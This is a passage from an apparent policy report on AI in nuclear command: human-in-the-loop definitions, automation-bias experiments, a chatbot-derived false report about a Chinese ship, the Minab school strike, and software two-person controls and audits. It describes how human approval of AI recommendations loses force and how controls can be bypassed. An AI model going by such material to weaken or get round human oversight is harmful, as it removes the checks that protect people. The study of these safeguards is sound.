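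The differences matter for Neuman's routing proposal. It is clearly compatible with the Biden–Xi statement, because the president would still decide. It also seems compatible with section 1638 if crews keep validating the message themselves. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. Under the 2022 statement, however, delivering the order is surely an action critical to executing the decision, so a person would have to be involved in the routing.

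Nobody has settled how much human involvement would be enough. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop when a weapon requires an operator to select and authorize specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine, but the machine doesn't need that person's permission to act. These definitions were written for weapons that attack targets, and they don't fit a warning system or a message router. Neuman described the human in the loop as someone who checks data, while Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the audience at the same symposium that the human would be the president.

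The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that governments had not agreed on definitions or guidelines for the principle and were not actively discussing how to enforce it. Agreement is difficult partly because some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials from these governments feared it would legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the wording from a 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking these governments' support. Even an agreed definition would be hard to verify, because no state lets another inspect its command system.

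### Keeping AI out, or using it to gain time

The best argument for keeping AI out of nuclear decisions is that nobody can test it well enough. To be 95 percent confident that software fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million realistic trials without a failure. There have been only a handful of nuclear crises, and Shanahan argues that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He therefore favors the precautionary principle, under which those who want to add AI must first show that it is safe.

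Shanahan also warns that AI could influence a launch decision without being part of the launch system. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarize reports about an enemy's army, and that summary might shape the assessment that reaches the president. A ban on AI in launch equipment would not prevent this. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. But he does not want a complete ban on AI, because he expects it to be very useful for designing warheads and keeping them safe. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also identifies benefits in planning and in predicting which parts will need maintenance.

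People who want AI in warning and planning can reply that the existing system isn't safe either. Technical faults have caused several false alarms, and analysts may not be able to keep up with the growing volume of data. Leaders elsewhere can also have far less time to decide than those in Washington. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Rhombus says its system helped calm a flare-up between the two countries by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. The company has an interest in this account, but it shows how AI could make war less likely.

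Software that can only cast doubt on an alarm might delay a response to a real attack. This mainly threatens the "always" half of the always/never rule, and a country with submarines at sea can tolerate some delay. Software that can raise an alarm by itself threatens the "never" half, because a mistake could start a war. That is a good reason to adopt the first kind sooner and to demand much more evidence for the second.

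AI outside the command system could still use up any time gained. Shanahan worries most about software that tracks an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers. A government that expected to lose those forces would have more reason to launch early, however good its warning system was.

### Whether a machine makes threats more believable

A government might also automate launch to frighten its enemies. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A computer set to launch automatically would do so even when launching is irrational, so the other side may take the threat more seriously.

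They tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of Parliament read both forms in random order.

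| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

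The theory's best support comes from the first survey, in which 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the human-controlled one. But participants had also read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second survey, the effect on support was no longer significant.

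The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them less willing to cross the line even though they did not think nuclear use was significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to a machine. Both explanations are possible, but the original theory relies on a different mechanism.

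The accident figures raise another difficulty. Let *p* be the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line, and *a* the chance of accidental use if it does not. Giving in reduces the danger by only

p − a.

In the first survey, automation raised both numbers by about the same amount, so giving in added no more safety than before. Among MPs, the difference fell slightly, from 12.2 to 10.9 points. A government that calculated this way would have no extra reason to yield to a machine. The participants may instead have reacted to the general sense of danger, as real leaders might.

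A real threat would also be harder to believe than the one in the surveys, in which British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on. A government could claim to have automated its launch while secretly keeping a way to stop it, and its enemies could not reliably check. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could weaken the threat. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that no government is likely to hand the decision to a machine.

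In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a country such as Russia might be tempted to use automated launch to shield an invasion. They do not recommend it, and their evidence is too mixed to show that it would work, but a leader who saw only the favorable results might try it. That temptation is a reason to make the pledges on human control more precise, because a government that has promised only "human control" could argue that a person kept control by switching the system on.

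## Whether people still decide when software prepares the choice

An officer who must approve the use of a weapon may have little left to decide if software has already picked the targets, gathered the evidence and recommended an action. American forces relied heavily on such software in the 2026 war with Iran, and researchers have tested how people respond to a machine's advice. Nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional weapons, and only part of it applies to nuclear ones.

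### How an approval loses its force

An approving officer who can reject what the software shows him still can't weigh a report it left out. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), warns that software now does so much of the work in turning intelligence into recommendations that a design flaw can have outsized effects.

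Feldstein also thinks officers have far too little time to review each target. The Pentagon's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, exists partly to save time and staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. This leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

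In Iran, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. A single team approving 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each. Seven teams working without a break could give each target ten minutes. Planners had probably approved many of the first day's targets before the war, so the actual reviews may have been longer. But even over the whole month, the attackers hit an average of about one target every three minutes, day and night.

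Approval is also a weaker check when an officer must justify refusing but not agreeing. If 99 of 100 recommended targets are correct, an officer who approves them all without looking makes 99 correct decisions. A careful colleague who catches the bad target but wrongly rejects two good ones makes 98, and has three refusals to explain. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, letting a bad target through can feel like inaction.

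Sometimes people make the main decision before any officer reviews a target. Keating cites reports in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas members that was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the most important human choice was where to set that level.

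A second approver adds little if both people read the same screen. The software primes them both, as nurses often prime each other, so a single software error can make both checks fail. Someone who checks without the software may still be influenced by having used it before. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

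### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

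| | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Accepted an algorithm's wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The estimates cover the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against a guide. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, among other things. This matters because the civilians' practice score was about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

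The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both. Telling people that a system is unproven can therefore reduce their reliance on it, at least if they have learned to take such warnings seriously.

West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, which may explain why they did better than the civilians. The experiment can't prove this, because the cadets had volunteered for the survey and AI had become much more familiar in the three years since the civilians took it.

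Both groups also seemed to refuse correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high, because only about half the trials offered correct advice, and people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

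A harder task produced much more deference. In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 rounds they briefly saw eight images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one was marked. A humanlike robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. When it agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 percent.

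Some of this deference was reasonable. When two equally reliable observers disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so participants who thought the robot was as reliable as they were had no reason to prefer their own memory. But they had no evidence that the robot was reliable, and they never found out during the simulation whether they had been right.

In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. An officer who reviews a list prepared by software sees the machine's answer first, which may be worse. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes an older experiment in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Essentially nobody chose person C unaided, but 35 percent did after learning that an AI had chosen C.

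Experience with AI helps people avoid relying on it too much, but perhaps not at first. The young civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Making the software more reliable can increase the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

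### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which also summarizes the CNN article, says an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest.

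American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Keating writes that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and that one source believed the incident "almost started a war".

It is not publicly known who found the error or how. The analyst evidently didn't check the chatbot's answer well enough, and the report got past the people who planned the boarding. They may not have known a chatbot was involved, in which case they had no special reason to doubt the report. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. The time needed to organize a boarding may therefore have been one of the more important safeguards.

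Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the public accounts don't establish that the analyst trusted the chatbot more than a human source. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in the data and harder to see its origin. The case supports Shanahan's warning about chatbot summaries, since the error spread far enough that aircraft took off because of it.

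### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, and other counts are similar. American officials have told reporters that US forces were responsible, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of the details come from unnamed officials.

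CCTV (2026), China's state broadcaster, summarized American press reports that the site had once counted as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. American analysts reportedly noticed this crucial change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Military Times reported in March that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had produced the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

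Some of the command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, these officers, like the nurses who expected a second check, may have looked less carefully even though the software was not checking the information.

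It is also unclear what the human approval consisted of. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but this was not an official finding. If he is right, the strike could have satisfied a rule requiring a human in the loop, but the approval could have protected the school only if someone had compared the target with newer information.

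AI was probably only part of the cause, since the outdated entry could also have misled a planner working by hand. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan article, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that also mentioned staffing cuts. Shanahan argued that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. Software seems to have let a depleted workforce act on old information faster than anyone could check it.

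### Mistakes without AI

People made similar mistakes long before Maven. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. They probably would not have shot it down if they had trusted the system more.

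In December 2024 another cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter jet during an attack by the Houthis, a rebel group in Yemen. The ship had identified the jet as a Houthi missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a lawyer with the carrier group noticed that the supposed missile now appeared as friendly, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch did not order a halt for almost five minutes. The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

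Other accidents suggest that people trusted machines too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe two in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air defense system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Crews routinely relied on the automatic settings.

The best reply to critics of AI is that software can look for reasons to doubt a target without getting tired. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures after the Minab school strike and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence. Keating reports that Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

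An example with invented numbers shows the benefit. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the others. Officers would get about 59 flags, nine of them correct. Spending an hour on each flagged target would take less time than spending four minutes on all 1,000. But if officers treated the other 941 as cleared, they would miss the tenth wrong target. The software also needs the right information. A second review would have caught the error at Minab only if it had included the analysts' 2019 record or newer images.

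Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing procedures could speed up such errors. He thinks checking the results afterward matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

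### How far this applies to nuclear release

A president considering a nuclear launch would face one decision, without the pressure of making hundreds of approvals a day, as in conventional targeting. People may also be more skeptical of a nuclear warning. Petrov doubted his computer, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. An officer would therefore not necessarily accept a false attack warning 8 percent of the time, or 58 percent.

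The danger of outdated target data carries over more directly. Nobody on the president's brief call could check whether every site in a prepared strike still matches its database entry. Firing crews couldn't catch an outdated entry either, because their codes authenticate the order, not the target data.

Warning officers also work under some of the conditions that encouraged overtrust in the experiments. They rarely see a real attack, so they get little feedback on how well the system would detect one. If better software made false alarms very rare, Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that officers would become worse at catching the remaining ones. They might also overlook a real attack that the software missed, a mistake the West Point experiment did not test for.

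The largest difference is time. Someone found the mistake about the Chinese ship after the operation had begun but before the boarding. In a launch on warning, officers would have only minutes to find such a mistake before launch. A second officer could use those minutes to challenge a false alarm, but only with information that did not come from the same software. None of these experiments gave two officers the same warning, so they can't show how much a second officer would help.

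## Building and auditing two-person consent in software

Software that prepares a decision can also be built to require two people's agreement before carrying it out. Programmers can enforce this with cryptography instead of two key switches 12 feet apart. Cryptography proves only that two keys were used, so the rest of the design has to give the second person a real chance to object.

### Splitting a secret

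Dividing a code between two people by giving each of them half weakens it. Someone who holds six digits of a 12-digit code has only a million possibilities left to try, instead of a trillion. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, called secret sharing, in which holding one share gives a person no information about the secret.

Suppose the secret is 42. A computer picks a random number, here 15, and uses it as the slope of a line:

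y = 42 + 15x (modulo 97).

"Modulo 97" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97, so every result is between 0 and 96. Three keyholders receive one value each: 57 at x = 1, 72 at x = 2 and 87 at x = 3. The computer then erases the secret and the slope.

Any two keyholders can recover the secret, because two points determine a line. The values 57 and 72 give a slope of 72 − 57 = 15, and one step back from 57 gives the secret, 57 − 15 = 42. The values 57 and 87 differ by 30 over two steps, so they give the same slope and secret.

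A keyholder who has only the 57 can't rule out any secret. It could be 10 if the slope were 47, or 80 if the slope were 74, because 80 + 74 = 154, which leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 97. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely.

A real system would use a far larger number than 97, because anyone could try all 97 codes. It could also require three people by using a curve instead of a line. A spare share protects the "always" half of the always/never rule, because if one keyholder dies, the other two can still act. But if a keyholder mistypes 72 as 70, the computer would recover 44 instead of the secret, and the lock would reject it. The computer that combines the shares also briefly holds the whole secret, so anyone who controls it may not need a share.

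Secret sharing guarantees that two shares went into the calculation, but not that two people thought about the request. One keyholder may lend a share to the other, or a program logged in under the second person's name could supply the second share. Pedersen distinguishes engineered controls, such as a safe with two locks, from human ones, which depend on people following a procedure. Secret sharing is an engineered control, but it works only if people follow the rule of keeping their shares to themselves.

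### Making two people do the same work

One way to make the second person think is to have both people do the whole job separately. *Two-Person Control Administration*, by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, describes a system called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice") that does this for computer administrators. Bellovin also wrote the histories of permissive action links.

ISE-T gives each of two administrators an isolated copy of the machine to work in, then compares the files they changed and alters the real machine only if the changes match. As in an independent check in a hospital, the second person produces an answer before seeing the first person's. The designers also propose a mode in which a senior administrator approves a junior's changes without repeating the work. This is closer to the primed checks that had no significant effect on nurses' errors.

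Nine experienced computer users tried a prototype on 11 tasks.

| Result | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes matched | 8 | Installing a program in different ways |
| Changes failed to match, though the users were doing legitimate work | 2 | Installing a service that generates a random encryption key |
| Changes failed to match, as intended | 1 | Creating a hidden way back into the machine |

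Even in two of the eight matching tasks, some users chose a different method, and ISE-T reported the differences. In the last task, each user created a different hidden entrance, so ISE-T flagged them all. A single rogue administrator should be even easier to catch, since an honest partner would not create a hidden entrance at all. But two administrators who conspired could avoid being flagged by agreeing to create the same one.

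When the changes don't match, ISE-T shows both administrators the differences so that they can confer and try again. This is practical, but the second attempt is no longer independent, because one administrator can copy the other.

Potter and colleagues concede that doing everything twice is too expensive for many companies, but they think banks, governments and armed forces could accept the cost for high-risk work. In a nuclear force, the method would suit target lists and software updates better than launch orders, because a crew has almost nothing to work out when it receives a launch order. If two planners had separately checked the school in Minab against different records, they might have disagreed about what the building was.

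### Designing the second approval

Usually, one person will propose an action and another will approve it. The second person then needs a separate source of information, and the two sources will sometimes disagree. If two data feeds are each wrong once in 1,000 requests, independently, they will disagree about once in 500, and somebody must then find out which is right. The software should also record each person's judgment before showing either of them the other's answer or the software's recommendation, since automation bias can affect both people at once.

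An enforced delay gives people time to change their minds or raise an alarm. The software accepts both approvals but waits before acting, and anyone with authority can cancel in the meantime. The Minuteman's one-vote timer works much like this. A day's wait does little harm when the request is to update software or add a keyholder, but a launch under attack cannot wait that long. The people who are waiting must not control the clock, or they could set it forward.

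The software can also require each person to type a reason before approving, so that an auditor can later compare the reason with what happened. Refusing should require a reason of the same length, so that approving isn't the easier choice. Many people will soon paste in the same phrase every time, but an auditor can count the identical reasons, which would be a sign that approval has become a habit.

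A physical switch protects against software faults. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's project page *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists "arm/safe" switches, which prevent a detonation even if other safety steps fail. To be effective, the switch has to break the circuit, because a faulty or hostile program can ignore a switch that only sends it a signal. But a switch that no program can close also blocks a valid order when nobody is left to close it by hand.

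Designers must also decide what the software does when the link to the second person fails. If it accepts a single approval, anyone who can cut the link can bypass the second person. If it still requires both, a broken cable blocks valid requests unless there is a backup link. Approvals should expire so that nobody can use an old one after the link returns and circumstances have changed.

ISE-T has an audit mode for an administrator who must act alone. It applies the changes immediately and stores a secure record of them, linked to a numbered request, so that a colleague can later compare the work with the task. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious administrator could create a backdoor before anyone reviewed the changes. That risk may be acceptable for an office computer, where a colleague can undo most damage, but it would not be for a weapon, because nobody can undo a launch.

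### Who can change the rule

In software, a two-person rule is a setting that somebody can change. An administrator may be able to act alone if they can lower the number of approvals from two to one, create a second account or reset a colleague's password.

Suppose each of two keyholders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning traitor in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that both do so in the same year is about 1 in a million. But if one administrator with the same 1 in 1,000 chance can bypass the rule, the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 1,000. With five such administrators it is about 1 in 200, which is higher than with a single keyholder and no administrators.

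Potter and colleagues note that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union, administered some of the bureau's counterintelligence computers, so he could check whether the FBI was investigating him. They argue that dividing duties among administrators doesn't stop one who can replace the software that enforces the division.

ISE-T closes much of this gap by applying the two-person rule to administrators. But someone still has to install ISE-T, maintain the machine it runs on and supply its updates. An auditor should therefore list everyone who can add a keyholder, change the number of approvals, set the clock, replace the software or edit the log, and check that each action also requires two people. The list should name individuals instead of job titles, because one person may hold two jobs.

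### Testing with false requests

An auditor can plant false requests among the real ones to measure whether the second person catches them. If the approvers reject all 300 planted requests, the true rate of wrongful approval, *p*, could still be about 1 percent. The chance of rejecting all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is just under 1 percent, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

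If no test produces a wrongful approval, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of wrongful approvals. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests, or more than eight years at one a day. A single wrongful approval among the 300 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

These figures assume that the approvers treat each test as real. If they recognize 270 of the 300 as tests, only 30 count, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5 percent. Rehearsal has a similar effect, because approvers may remember the answer to a false request they have seen before but be unable to spot a new one. If the 300 requests are variations on ten tricks, they may count for little more than ten tests, and the upper limit would be about 26 percent. People also share answers, as they did in the cheating at Malmstrom.

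The tests should therefore be new and unannounced, and some should arrive at inconvenient hours. Afterward, the auditor can ask the approvers which requests they recognized as tests. The tests should also include valid requests, because a pair who refused everything would score perfectly on the false ones.

Recording each approver's answers separately helps show whether their errors are independent. If two approvers, judging alone, would each accept 30 of 300 false requests and their errors are independent, both should accept about three of the same requests. An overlap of 15 would suggest a shared cause, such as a misleading screen or a common gap in training.

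Nuclear forces can't safely plant false launch orders in a live system. A drill in Hawaii set off a public alert, and frequent false orders could also teach crews to assume that a real one is a test. A simulator avoids both dangers, but everyone in it knows that no missile will launch. Shanahan considers exercises and simulations crucial but insufficient. Planting false requests is more informative for routine tasks, such as opening a storage site or installing an update, because approvers see these requests often enough that a false one doesn't stand out.

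### Fail-safe reviews and AI risk assessments

Proposals to examine whole nuclear systems, including their software, have gone further than proposals to test individual approvals. A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent search for ways a state's weapons could be used by accident or without authorization. Unlike arms control, it requires no agreement with another country.

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) finds that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. The Kirkpatrick committee conducted one between 1990 and 1992, and Congress ordered another in the defense act for 2022. Semi-independent outsiders with access to secret information carried out both.

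According to NTI, the newer review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that no briefing had taken place, and noted that the Trump administration had not commented publicly on the findings. Outsiders can learn little about what the review changed, since even specialists' accounts differ on whether Congress was briefed.

In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews that account for AI. It argued that earlier reviews could assume systems behave largely as designed and engineers can test them adequately, but that AI may undermine both assumptions. It also warned that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expertise.

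The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a more specific plan for the United States. Five defense and nuclear bodies would write a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear command and warhead maintenance. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it, with stricter oversight for warning systems than for software that models aging warheads. The tests would measure how often a model invents information, and how it and its operators respond to simulated attacks. Unlike ordinary software tests, they would include operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The plan's weakness is that the organizations responsible for adopting AI would also judge its risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for independent audits and regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations.

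There is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted the nuclear framework, but Congress has required something similar for military AI more broadly. The defense act for fiscal 2026 calls for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. ARI, an advocacy group, adds in its summary *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the level of scrutiny is to depend on the risk of each use. The act also creates a steering committee on advanced AI, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee's work must cover people's ability to override AI.

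The next defense act was unfinished in mid-October 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the Senate bill, lists a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch, along with rules for testing and human oversight of AI in weapons.

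The main objection to publishing a review's results is that they could show an enemy where to attack. Berghofer replies that governments can explain their safeguards without revealing weaknesses. France describes in its defense code how it separates the people who secure its weapons from those who would carry out a strike, and the government reports to parliament on these controls. Britain discloses much less. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that standards for testing commercial AI are already partly public. A government could therefore name the standard it used and keep the results secret, though outsiders would still have to trust that it had applied the standard honestly.

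Some governments without nuclear weapons worry instead that reducing risks will become a substitute for disarmament. Berghofer considers this fear reasonable but argues that nuclear-armed states should do both.

Cost is a weaker objection. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that modernizing American nuclear forces will cost $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years, and a review would add very little to that. Crews' and engineers' time is scarcer. Missile crews at Minot were already losing much of their time to inspections in 2013, so a new review would be easier to justify if it replaced some of those inspections.
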